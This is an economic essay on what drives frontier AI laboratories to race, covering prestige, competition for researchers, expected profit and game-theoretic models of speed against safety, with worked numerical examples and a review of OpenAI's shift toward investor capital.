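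Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins are simply harder to solve by controlling for the size of the molecule, which shrank the effect on quality by only about 10%. They also found that quality fell less steeply with a protein's importance in publicly funded groups whose job was to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible and who cared less about publishing first. Similarly, in a survey experiment across several fields, scientists who believed a project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

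The evidence is weaker for speed than for quality. In comparisons of projects by the same lead researcher, the difference in quality remained, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

Other teams eventually made up for most of the lost quality, but they nearly always had to run a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that, at about $120,000 per experiment, scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving rushed structures. This is good evidence that people will cut corners to be first even when they have no product to sell. It doesn't show that anyone would pay for a frontier model just to be first, because a protein structure costs so much less.

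Hill and Stein measured how much scientists lose by being scooped. After a team deposits a new structure in the Protein Data Bank, it stays hidden for months until its release, usually at publication. This allowed Hill and Stein to identify pairs of teams that had each finished the same structure before either could see the other's. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017 and compared the first team to release with the second.

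The losing paper received 21% fewer citations, which left it with 44% of the total for the two papers. Its authors also received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and the loss was larger for novices (34%) than for experienced scientists (16%). *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) describes a rule that rewards only whoever is first, however close the others were, but in structural biology, at least, a close second does much better than that rule implies.

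Scientists fear being scooped more than these results justify. The 822 structural biologists in one survey expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the paper that beat it. They also estimated a 27% chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication, when the actual chance was about 3%.

These beliefs matter because the gap between first and second place is what makes racing worthwhile. In the contest model, two equal teams together spend half of that gap. Suppose the credit for a discovery is worth 10 in all:

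- If the winner took everything, the teams would spend 5.
- With the split that Hill and Stein measured, about 5.6 to 4.4, they would spend 0.6.
- With the split that scientists expected, about 7.1 to 2.9, they would spend 2.1.

The exaggerated fear of coming second would more than triple the spending. Nobody has measured whether AI developers also overestimate the harm of coming second, but they have less evidence to judge it by than structural biologists, who can look up citations.

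Reputation also affects who gets the credit. Hill and Stein found that a well-known team received 65% of the citations when it beat an obscure one, while an obscure team that beat a well-known one received only 46%. If AI works the same way, a famous laboratory could come second to an unknown one and still get most of the attention.

A protein has one structure, so once a team has published it, nobody else can be first. An AI laboratory that falls behind, however, can retake the lead with its next model. Any single win or loss is therefore less decisive in AI.

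### Laboratories competing for rank

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, suggests that AI researchers may carry on despite their doubts because they fear that a competitor will scoop them and because winning would bring prestige. This is plausible, but the programme gives no evidence of how common these motives are. It also quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, saying that AI companies are trying to maximise revenue. Laboratories compete for rankings, which gives some idea of how much they care about credit, although most of these contests have a commercial side too.

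In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition for school pupils. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, after former medallists had graded its answers. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, after the olympiad's own markers had graded its answers. Hassabis said his company had waited because the organisers had asked AI developers to let the students be recognised first.

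The timing of OpenAI's announcement looks more like a contest for credit than an attempt to win customers or investors. Sales are a poor explanation for the hurry, since OpenAI said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for months. Fundraising is a better explanation, because OpenAI was raising billions of dollars that summer and a gold medal would have helped, but an investor would hardly have cared whether the news came on Saturday or Monday.

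The ranking on Chatbot Arena is harder to separate from sales. The site's users put a question to two unidentified models and choose the better answer, and the site turns these votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on the site before release and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10, according to The Logic.

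Choosing the best of many scores rewards luck as well as quality. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but chance gives their measured scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, compared with about 15 points if there were 10 versions. Real versions differ in quality, and it is fine for a company to release the best one, but if it publishes only its highest score, that score is partly due to luck.

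The researchers behind the study had an interest in the ranking. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they explain that the project began after they submitted models from Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google, and noticed that the site seemed to show one of those models to users less often than closed models. That doesn't make their count of 27 wrong. Customers and investors both look at rankings, so commercial interest explains the private testing at least as well as prestige does.

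Llama 4 is better evidence that prestige was a motive, because Meta gave the model away. Yann LeCun, who spent more than a decade at Meta and was one of its leading AI scientists, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun also said Zuckerberg was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

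LeCun was leaving to start his own company, so he wasn't a neutral witness. If his account is right, Meta's staff risked their credibility to improve the ranking of a free product. Meta did have commercial reasons to want a good result, because it was asking shareholders to accept heavy spending on AI and wanted outside developers to build on Llama. But Zuckerberg controls the company and makes his money from advertising, which didn't depend on where Llama 4 ranked that month.

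Developers also compete to have the best open-weight model, and in the summer of 2025 the lead was changing hands within weeks. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July, Alibaba released an improved Qwen3 ten days later, and another Chinese developer, Zhipu, released GLM-4.5 on 28 July. On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss, which Altman called the best and most usable open model in the world.

This contest comes closest to the situation after commoditisation, because anyone can copy the winning model on the day it appears. Even so, the competitors had commercial reasons to take part. Alibaba sells the cloud computing that customers need to run open models, Moonshot sells access to Kimi, and Zhipu was preparing to list on the Hong Kong stock market. OpenAI earned most of its money from closed models and could use a free one to draw developers away from Chinese alternatives. A high rank would have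 helped all four even if none of them cared about it for its own sake.

Announcing a result on a Saturday costs nothing, and submitting 27 versions to a website costs little compared with training them. These episodes suggest that the prestige of being first has some value, but they are little evidence of whether it is worth billions of dollars.

### Apollo and the end of a prestige race

The Apollo programme shows that people will sometimes spend a great deal to be first. The United States spent roughly $25 billion, at the prices of the time, on landing people on the Moon before the Soviet Union could, and it expected no revenue in return. In November 1962, President John F. Kennedy told the head of NASA, the American space agency, that he was "not that interested in space". He wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and his reasons included military strength and influence over other countries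 as well as prestige.

NASA received just under 1% of federal spending in 1961, when Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing. Its share peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, then fell to about 2.3% in 1969, the year of the first landing, and about 1% by 1975.

More than half of the fall in NASA's funding came before anyone had landed on the Moon. By the late 1960s NASA had finished most of its expensive construction, and the Vietnam War was competing for the same money. Funding didn't recover after the first landing. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972. The Soviet Union never sent anyone there. No country could be first again, and the US government was no longer willing to pay for a race.

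A prestige race in AI would take longer to end if it resembled a leaderboard, where a record may last only a few weeks and the loser can try again. The closest equivalent to the Moon landing would be building AGI. Everyone could agree that Neil Armstrong had reached the Moon, but developers define AGI differently, so one laboratory could declare victory while its rivals disputed the claim and kept going.

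## The view that laboratories race in order to hire

A laboratory may need prestige even if its leaders do not care about it, because researchers care where they work. On this view, the best researchers want the largest computers, the strongest colleagues and work that matters, and frontier laboratories offer all three. A laboratory that falls behind loses the people it needs to catch up, so it has to keep racing to retain its staff.

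### How a lead attracts researchers

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, so those with more chips can test more ideas and use larger models. In July 2025, Zuckerberg said recruits were asking him for the fewest people reporting to them and "the most GPUs", the chips that train AI models, according to Windows Central. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted him calling computing power per researcher an advantage "for attracting the best people" as well as for the work itself. He had a reason to stress chips rather than pay, because Meta was also offering recruits packages that were typically worth $200 million over four years, according to an estimate by the newsletter SemiAnalysis.

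Good researchers then extend the lead. According to an early email that OpenAI later published, "top people" produce powerful ideas, and large clusters of chips play a smaller role. But resources also seem to make people better at research. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) cites a study in which AI scientists who moved into industry saw their citations surge at first. Their new employers' resources probably made them more productive, although a famous employer could also have drawn attention to their papers.

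The mechanism has weak points. A person interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer warned that a "trophy case of researchers" achieves little without cohesion, and that public contests for expensive recruits can leave existing staff feeling undervalued. Some able people also want to work away from the frontier. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* describes research by Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann on why talented people turn down large technology companies for riskier startups that pay less. A small laboratory with an unusual idea may be able to hire well without leading.

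### What a trailing laboratory has to pay

A compensating differential is the pay a worker gives up for a better job, or demands for a worse one. Suppose a researcher would accept $2 million a year from the leading laboratory and values its chips and colleagues at another $1 million a year. A trailing laboratory must then offer $3 million to hire the same person. It could offer less if it let the researcher publish and the leader did not. The table assumes that publishing is worth $400,000 a year to the researcher, and that each laboratory employs 300 people with the same preferences.

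| Laboratory | Pay per researcher | Annual pay for 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader, keeps its work secret | $2.0m | $600m |
| Follower, keeps its work secret | $3.0m | $900m |
| Follower, publishes its work | $2.6m | $780m |

The secretive follower pays $300 million a year more than the leader for the same staff. A startup might have to cut its spending on chips to find that money, which would make it even less attractive to researchers. Meta could easily afford it. It spent $17 billion on servers, data centres and networks in the second quarter of 2025 alone, according to its earnings call (Meta, 2025), and $300 million is less than half of 1% of that spending at an annual rate. Zuckerberg told The Information that high pay for the best researchers was "still quite small compared to the overall investment". A rich company can therefore fall behind and catch up by paying more, so the fear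 of losing staff should matter most to laboratories with less money.

### Stern's comparison of job offers

It is hard to tell from salaries alone whether researchers give up pay for better research conditions, because the best researchers tend to get both. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoids this problem by comparing different job offers made to the same person.

He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job and looking for a permanent one. His main sample had 164 offers to 66 people, each of whom had received at least two. For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication and whether the biologist could continue existing research. He described employers as science-oriented if they let researchers pursue and publish their own work.

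Stern expected science to affect pay in two opposing ways. Researchers who enjoy it should accept less. But it may also make them more productive, for instance by giving the firm early access to other people's discoveries, and they may get a share of the gain. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the resulting wage as:

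w = γ × β₀ + γ × (φ × β_S − α_S) × SCI

Here γ is the researcher's ability and β₀ is the pay per unit of ability in a job without science. SCI is 1 if the employer is science-oriented and 0 if it isn't. β_S is the extra output that science makes possible, φ is the researcher's share of it, and α_S is how much the researcher values doing science.

Suppose β₀ is $100,000, the researcher's share of the extra output is $20,000 and the taste for science is worth $30,000. A researcher with an ability of 1 would earn $100,000 without science and $90,000 with it. One with an ability of 1.5 would earn $150,000 without it and $135,000 with it. If only the abler researcher takes the science job, an outsider sees that job paying $35,000 more, even though the abler researcher gave up $15,000 to take it.

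Stern's data followed this pattern. Across all the job offers, the more science-oriented ones paid more. But when he compared offers made to the same person, the more science-oriented ones paid less, even when he left out university jobs. He concluded that scientists do give up pay to be scientists, once their ability is taken into account.

The sample was small, and the method works only if all the offers were equally serious and the science-oriented jobs weren't also better in ways the survey missed. Stern found that accepted offers resembled rejected ones, which is some evidence that the offers were equally serious.

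The formula also complicates the claim about AI laboratories. Researchers enjoy having chips, but chips also greatly increase what they can produce. If researchers get a large enough share of that gain, the leading laboratory will pay more than its followers, not less. It would still have the advantage in hiring, because a follower would have to pay even more to make up for its worse working conditions.

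Leading AI researchers also get several offers at once, so Stern's method would suit them. The nearest public equivalent to Stern's data is a claim in Fortune (2025) that several people turned down Meta to work at OpenAI or Anthropic. They may have preferred the work, but both companies pay partly in shares, and someone who expected the shares to rise might not have been giving up money.

### Publishing as part of the pay

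Publication gives researchers credit that, unlike a bonus, they can take with them to their next job. OpenAI's founders understood from the start that recruits valued it. In an email of 2 January 2016 (Internal Tech Emails), Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was right in the short term "for recruitment purposes", but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In early 2024, Zuckerberg gave investors a similar reason for releasing Llama. He said that researchers like open systems that many people will adopt, so open release "helps us recruit the best people" (Meta, 2024).

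DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, went further in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves. The interviewer asked how a company could protect itself if it gave its inventions away. In ChinaTalk's English translation, *Deepseek*, Liang replied that secrecy protects a company only temporarily and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage is its team, which learns as it works. He said the company loses nothing by publishing papers and code, and that technical people feel a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". In the translation by Sun (2025), he added that "Giving away is actually an additional honour" and that it makes a company culturally appealing.

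When the interviewer asked Liang how such a quiet company could remain the top choice for researchers, he said that DeepSeek worked on the hardest problems, and that these draw the best people. He also said that anyone on the team could use the company's chips without approval. He didn't present openness as the main attraction. Researchers get money as well as honour, since Sun reports that DeepSeek's salaries are extremely competitive.

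Liang's claim that publishing costs nothing depended on DeepSeek's circumstances. A hedge fund paid for the research, and Liang said that selling cloud services was not the main goal. A company that relies on sales can lose customers to cheaper hosts when it publishes a model. In the hypothetical example, publishing saves the follower $120 million a year in pay, so it makes sense only if the follower loses less than that in profit. Once free models have removed the margin, the follower has no profit to lose, so commoditisation would make openness a cheaper way to hire.

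The saving is smaller if some researchers don't care about publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering about their job preferences. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. If a third of the follower's 300 researchers would do the same, publishing would save it $80 million instead of $120 million.

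Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who came from top institutions, wanted more money than other candidates to give up publishing. Even when they could publish, they cost more to hire. Allowing publication may therefore reduce what laboratories must pay the most able people, though they would still be expensive.

Staff also keep their reputations when they change employers, so a laboratory that lets them become famous could help its rivals recruit them. *The Price of Silence*, an extended abstract by Sauermann and Roach based on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, points out that some people may accept less pay in order to publish because publications will help them earn more later. They may then demand a raise or leave.

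*The Price of Silence* also predicts that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. The leading AI companies do not fit this prediction well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed, according to Fortune (2026), and they still attract leading researchers. They do publish some research, and a company can keep a model closed while still letting its researchers publish. But chips, money or a sense of mission seem able to make up for a good deal of secrecy.

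Meta changed what it offered recruits in the summer of 2025. Zuckerberg wrote that the company might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025) at about the time he was recruiting with chips and record pay. This fits the theory of compensating differentials, which predicts that an employer offering less openness should have to offer more of something else. However, Meta would have had to pay more anyway after Llama 4 failed.

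### Freedom as part of the pay

Employers can also offer researchers a choice of what to work on. Royle (August 2026), in *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't*, reported Liang saying that DeepSeek sets no performance targets, that it hopes assigned work will take up no more than half of an employee's time, and that staff can do what they like with the rest.

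Williams's slides include a model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein (2008) that helps explain when this is a good bargain. In the model, scientists accept a lower wage if they can choose their own projects. An employer who wants the right to direct them must pay extra, but gets more work on the projects closest to becoming products.

Suppose a scientist would need another $100,000 to work on a project they dislike, and there is a 40% chance that they will dislike the project their employer prefers. The right to direct the scientist costs the employer $40,000 on average. If work on the preferred project has a 50% chance of success, directing the scientist raises the chance that the project succeeds from 30% to 50%, because a scientist free to choose would work on it only 60% of the time. If success is worth $1 million, the employer gains $200,000 before subtracting that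 cost. If free models cut the value of success to $150,000, the gain is only $30,000, and the employer would do better to let the scientist choose.

A laboratory with little to sell could keep good researchers on lower pay by giving them more freedom. But training a frontier model takes a coordinated effort and a great many chips, and researchers who follow their own interests may not choose to spend their time trying to beat a rival's release date. The freedom that keeps them at the laboratory might therefore not help it race.

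### Whether anyone would still need the researchers

Laboratories hire researchers to build models, so demand for researchers should fall if models earn nothing. If a researcher would raise a laboratory's annual margin by $5 million, a company interested only in profit would pay up to $5 million a year to hire them. If its models earned no margin, the company would pay nothing. It would then have no reason to outbid rivals for researchers, and so no reason to stay ahead in order to attract them.

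The reply is that prestige and mission also create demand for researchers. A founder who wants to be remembered for building AGI, or to keep it from a careless rival, needs people who can build it. If that founder values a researcher's contribution at $1 million a year, the job still exists, but the maximum pay falls to a fifth of what it was.

Whether the researcher would accept a lower offer depends on the alternatives. If every laboratory had lost its profit margin, rival offers would have fallen too, but a hedge fund might still pay well for the same skills. Some researchers would stay for the work, and by accepting lower pay they would help fund the race.

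Researchers who accept lower pay would save a laboratory little compared with what it spends on computing. If 1,000 researchers each gave up $1 million a year, their employer would save $1 billion a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of more than $10 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

### A motive or an amplifier

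Hiring seems to amplify the other motives for racing more than it acts as a separate motive. When one laboratory buys more chips, for whatever reason, its rivals may have to buy more too or lose staff to it. Suppose each extra dollar of spending leads to another 40 cents for this reason, those 40 cents lead to another 16, and so on. Total spending is then 1/(1 − 0.4), or about $1.67, for every original dollar.

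Adding this effect to the earlier contest between four laboratories gives:

| What first place brings | Spending before the hiring effect | Spending after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales and prestige | 75 | 125 |
| Prestige only | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The race is larger in the first two rows, but losing the sales still removes 90% of it. If nobody has any other reason to race, competition for staff doesn't create one.

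The effect might not stay at 40 cents. Laboratories with less money could not hire away one another's staff so aggressively, which would weaken the effect, but they might rely more on attractions other than pay. *Pay and Beyond* (2025), a study of job advertisements, found that before generative AI, small and medium-sized firms hiring AI staff often used benefits as a partial substitute for wages, while large companies tended to offer both high wages and benefits. But those benefits were things like parental leave and remote work. Access to a frontier computing cluster costs far more to provide, so a poor laboratory could not easily offer it in place of a salary.

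Hiring comes closest to being a separate motive at a company that can also use the researchers in its other businesses. Meta told investors in July 2025 that a new AI recommendation model had increased the rate at which ads led to sales or other responses by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. If a frontier laboratory helped Meta recruit people who could build such models, it might be worth keeping even if the laboratory's own models earned nothing directly. But Meta would still be running the laboratory for profit, and it could probably recruit advertising engineers without trying to build superintelligence.

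### If AI does the research

Laboratories may eventually need fewer researchers because AI does more of the work. On the same call in July 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta had begun to see its AI systems slowly improve themselves, then described the elite team he was hiring. Zvi's reading is that by late 2026 this kind of improvement had become central to Anthropic's plans.

How this affects hiring depends on what limits the laboratory. Suppose a project takes ten researchers and AI does 80% of their work, leaving enough for two people. If the laboratory has the chips to run five times as many projects, it still needs ten people. If it can't run more projects, it needs only two. Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity makes the second case more likely for now.

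The two staff who remain out of ten might each be worth more than before. If each of the ten directed $10 million of computing a year, and good judgement made that computing 10% more productive, each person's judgement was worth $1 million a year. Two people sharing the same $100 million would each direct $50 million, so each person's judgement would be worth $5 million a year. Competition for staff could then become fiercer while involving fewer people.

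Human researchers still seemed to matter in 2026. Google was still losing researchers that year, and DeepSeek would have little reason to leave half of its employees' time free if it didn't value their ideas. But a lead could come to depend less on hiring, because a laboratory's best research assistant may be an unreleased model, which rivals can't get by offering higher salaries. A laboratory that fell behind would then have worse research assistants as well as less attractive jobs.

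Free models would limit this disadvantage. If they remain about four months behind the best closed ones, any laboratory with enough chips could use AI systems that do research nearly as well as the leader's, without persuading anyone to join.

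## The view that expected profit explains the rest

If the need to hire only amplifies other motives, prestige and mission may only amplify them too. On this view, laboratories care about all three because they expect AI to make a great deal of money, and they would mostly stop racing if they no longer expected that. The expected profit includes whatever AGI might earn in the future, so a laboratory that loses money today can still be racing for profit.

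### Profit behind the other motives

Researchers at frontier laboratories get much of their pay in shares, which are claims on the company's future profits. Suppose a researcher gets $1 million in salary and $4 million in shares each year. If investors decided that free models would prevent the company from ever making a profit, the shares would be nearly worthless and the researcher's pay would fall by almost 80%.

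Someone who accepts a lower offer that includes shares may also be betting that the shares will rise. Turning down $5 million in cash for $1 million in cash and $3 million in shares looks like giving up $1 million for better work or a better cause, but someone who expects the shares to triple thinks they are choosing $10 million over $5 million.

Prestige also has monetary value. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it listed, so a result that persuaded investors to expect 1% more profit would be worth about $20 billion to its shareholders. A high valuation also makes it cheaper to raise money. A company worth $1.25 trillion can raise $50 billion by selling new shares amounting to 3.8% of the company, but at half that valuation it would have to sell 7.4%.

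A mission can help persuade staff to accept less cash, and a reputation for safety can win over investors and cautious customers. If a laboratory no longer expected to profit, prestige and mission would be much less useful to it.

This argument shows that prestige and mission are profitable, but founders may still want them for their own sake. They may also seek profit to serve the mission. Anthropic, for example, describes its sales as a way to pay for research and gain influence. As long as profit and mission favour the same spending, outsiders can't easily tell which is the underlying motive.

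### Which laboratories survive

Founders' motives may matter less if investors decide which laboratories continue. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that the surviving firms in an industry can look as if they maximise profit even if none of them set out to, because firms that lose money disappear. In AI, a laboratory that can't persuade anyone to pay for its next cluster of chips falls behind the frontier, whatever its founders' motives.

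Suppose 100 laboratories start out and 10 of them put profit first. In each funding round, 80% of the profit-seekers raise enough to continue, but 40% of the others do. After four rounds, about four profit-seekers and two others remain. Profit-seekers have grown from a tenth of the field to nearly two-thirds, although no founder has changed priorities.

Selection could also favor less cautious companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage, for example because delaying a model for more testing can lose customers to a less careful competitor. But CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, finds that although AI companies are increasingly focused on revenue, their markets differ in how much safety and security customers want. A company whose customers wanted a lot of both could gain by being careful.

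Selection is a weaker explanation when there are only a handful of laboratories with few rounds of funding behind them. In the example, a third of the survivors still don't put profit first. Selection also rewards attracting money, which is different from earning it. A founder with a persuasive mission may be able to raise money for years without making a profit, and one who controls a rich company may not need to persuade anyone.

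### Racing for a prize that isn't worth it

Competition could keep companies racing even if they expected AGI to leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every firm. In the model, when more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

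In the model, each firm expects to gain from AGI as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, each expects to lose, because it has a smaller chance of winning and faces a greater risk of catastrophe, but it races anyway. Dziuda explained in an article published by her university's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well "participate and hope to be the one that wins".

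The following simplified version has the same ingredients, but its formulas and numbers are not from the paper. Each laboratory puts a share a of its resources into speed. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's spending on speed, and if it wins, the chance of doom is also a. Winning safely is worth V to the winner and nothing to the others, while doom costs every laboratory D. When n identical laboratories each make their best choice given what the others are doing, the share is:

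a = (n − 1) × V / [(2n − 1) × V + n × D]

The average value of AGI to each laboratory is then:

(1 − a) × V/n − a × D

The table sets D at 100 and compares a prize of 200 with one of 20.

| Laboratories | Risk of doom (prize of 200) | Value of AGI to each | Risk of doom (prize of 20) | Value of AGI to each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25% | 50 | 8% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 31% | 15 | 10% | −4 |
| 4 | 33% | 0 | 11% | −7 |
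| 5 | 35% | −9 | 12% | −8 |

With five laboratories and the larger prize, each laboratory expects to lose 9. But a laboratory that dropped out while the others carried on would expect to lose 35, because it would still face the risk of doom but could no longer win.

The critical number of laboratories in this version is 2 + V/D, so cutting the prize by 90% lowers it from 4 to 2.2. Three laboratories would then put 10% of their resources into speed instead of 31%, which would make the race much safer, but each would now expect to lose by racing.

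In the model, companies also have a selfish reason to call for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A chief executive who asks for such rules could therefore be acting from conscience, self-interest or both.

### When a smaller prize doesn't slow the race

In the simplified version, only the ratio of V to D matters. If doom costs a company only its future profits, free models that cut those profits by 90% also cut the cost of doom by 90%, and the company has as much reason to race as before.

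*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in this position. In the model, a firm has reason to continue development when the percentage gain in profit exceeds the risk of disaster. If another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 3% but carry a 2% risk of ending them, the firm has reason to continue whether it expects to make $100 billion or $10 billion.

Free models would slow this race if they reduced the percentage gain to, say, 1%, and each firm could see when the other had stopped. The gain could well fall that far, because free models mainly threaten the extra amount that customers pay for the newest model.

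Free models would also leave laboratories with less money. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make AGI less likely to be catastrophic if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more likely if it is above. This may be because a firm that expects to gain from AGI is impatient for it, and extra resources shorten the wait, so the firm can put a larger share into safety. A firm that expects to lose from AGI would like to delay it, but it has less to gain from holding back if its rivals have enough resources to build it soon anyway.

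Losing revenue would therefore make a crowded race slower and safer. In a race between only two or three firms, losing revenue could delay AGI but make its arrival more dangerous.

### Adding prestige and mission

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that being first is very valuable, and their model doesn't separate money from prestige or mission. In the simplified version, prestige can be added to the prize. If free models cut the commercial prize from 200 to 20 but prestige was worth another 20, three laboratories would put 16% of their resources into speed, compared with 10% without prestige.

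A laboratory with a mission also cares which rival wins if it loses. With no prize, identical laboratories in the simplified version put nothing into speed. But if a laboratory has one careless rival that puts 20% of its resources into speed for its own reasons, the laboratory does best to put in about 8%, even without a prize. It then has a 29% chance of winning, and its AGI would carry an 8% risk of doom instead of the rival's 20%. A model that omits this motive can therefore overstate how much racing depends on the prize.

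One founder who wanted glory could also keep companies that only wanted profit racing as fast as the founder's own. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that might destroy them all. They all choose the same level of this activity even if some value the prize more than others, and whether they can settle at a given level depends only on the most reckless player. In the contest model used earlier for prestige, by contrast, a rival with less to gain spends less.

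Polborn's model also implies that more competitors make the race less reckless, the opposite of what he and his co-authors found in 2026. Conclusions about the effect of adding firms seem to depend heavily on how economists model the race.

### How much speed the prize explains

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a commercial prize. Three laboratories divide their computing between customers, safety and research on more capable models. Slowing down leaves more time for safety research, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it lowers that risk, measured as a sum of monthly risks, by at least:

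N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the cost of waiting a month. That cost is multiplied by N because each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger its speed adds for everyone. κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so the prize accounts for most of the threshold.

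The table covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. The middle row adapts one of Gan's results. He halved κ, which has the same effect on the threshold as cutting the prize by two-thirds.

| Commercial prize | Computing spent on capability research | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
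| Full | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Cut by two-thirds | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| None | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

This supports the profit view less strongly than it seems to, because Gan assumed that racing laboratories would spend 50% of their computing on research and then chose κ to produce that figure. Any other reason for hurrying would therefore count as part of the commercial prize. If half of the prize's effect came from the founders' desire to be first, eliminating the commercial half would reduce research to about 8% instead of 0.33%.

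Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Free models that trail the leader's by four months would slow the laboratories less, because the leader would still have a head start.

### OpenAI's need for capital

OpenAI shows how the need for investors can change a laboratory. It began as a nonprofit and applied for tax exemption in 2016. It told the tax authorities that its work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", Beaty (2024) reported for the Associated Press. Altman had lent it $10 million. In 2018 it received about $50 million and spent $51.5 million, according to a filing reproduced by Civic Intelligence.

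In March 2019, OpenAI created a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and later said that donations could not have covered this.

The partnership agreement, which OpenAI quoted in its tax filing for 2020, advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that OpenAI had no duty to make profits for them. Unlike most donors, however, investors could hope to turn $10 million into $1 billion.

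In December 2024, OpenAI said it again needed more capital than it had expected, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. In March 2025, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank reserved the right to cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI's capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation that October. Two months later, SoftBank completed an investment of $41 billion, according to Ebrahim (2026), of Tufts University.

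Willison compared OpenAI's tax filings from 2016 to 2024 and found that the company had changed its description of its mission.

| Tax year | Benefit to humanity | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | AI "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | Included |
| 2022 and 2023 | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Included |
| 2024 | AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | Omitted |

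The mission statement in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 includes the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Both are missing from the mission statement in the return for 2024, which is dated 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring. Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier filing had contained "safely", but the mission statement for 2018 did not. It said that OpenAI wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology".

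Dropping "safely" is weaker evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed than it seems. *An Open Letter* (2025), from the critics' group Not For Private Gain, quoted the new wording from the company's articles of incorporation in April 2025, before OpenAI filed it. OpenAI also kept a reference to AI that "safely benefits humanity" further down in its 2024 return. Dropping the phrase about financial return fits the restructuring better, since OpenAI was now selling ordinary shares to investors who expected to profit.

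Investors set only some of the terms. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing the change, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible. It spent $34 billion in 2025, about 660 times as much as in 2018, and it is hard to imagine donors providing that. But it needed so much money only because it was determined to stay at the frontier. It could have remained a small nonprofit researching cheaper models. The need for capital explains why OpenAI turned to investors who wanted a profit, but not why it wanted to build frontier AI. The founders' emails, disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, are better evidence of why it wanted to.

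### What would count against the profit view

There would be strong evidence against the profit view if founders had hurried because of a rival when neither they nor their backers expected to make money. A lack of revenue isn't enough, because startups often spend for years before they sell anything. A defender could always reply that the founders hoped for profits decades later, but a view that can explain any spending this way can't be tested.

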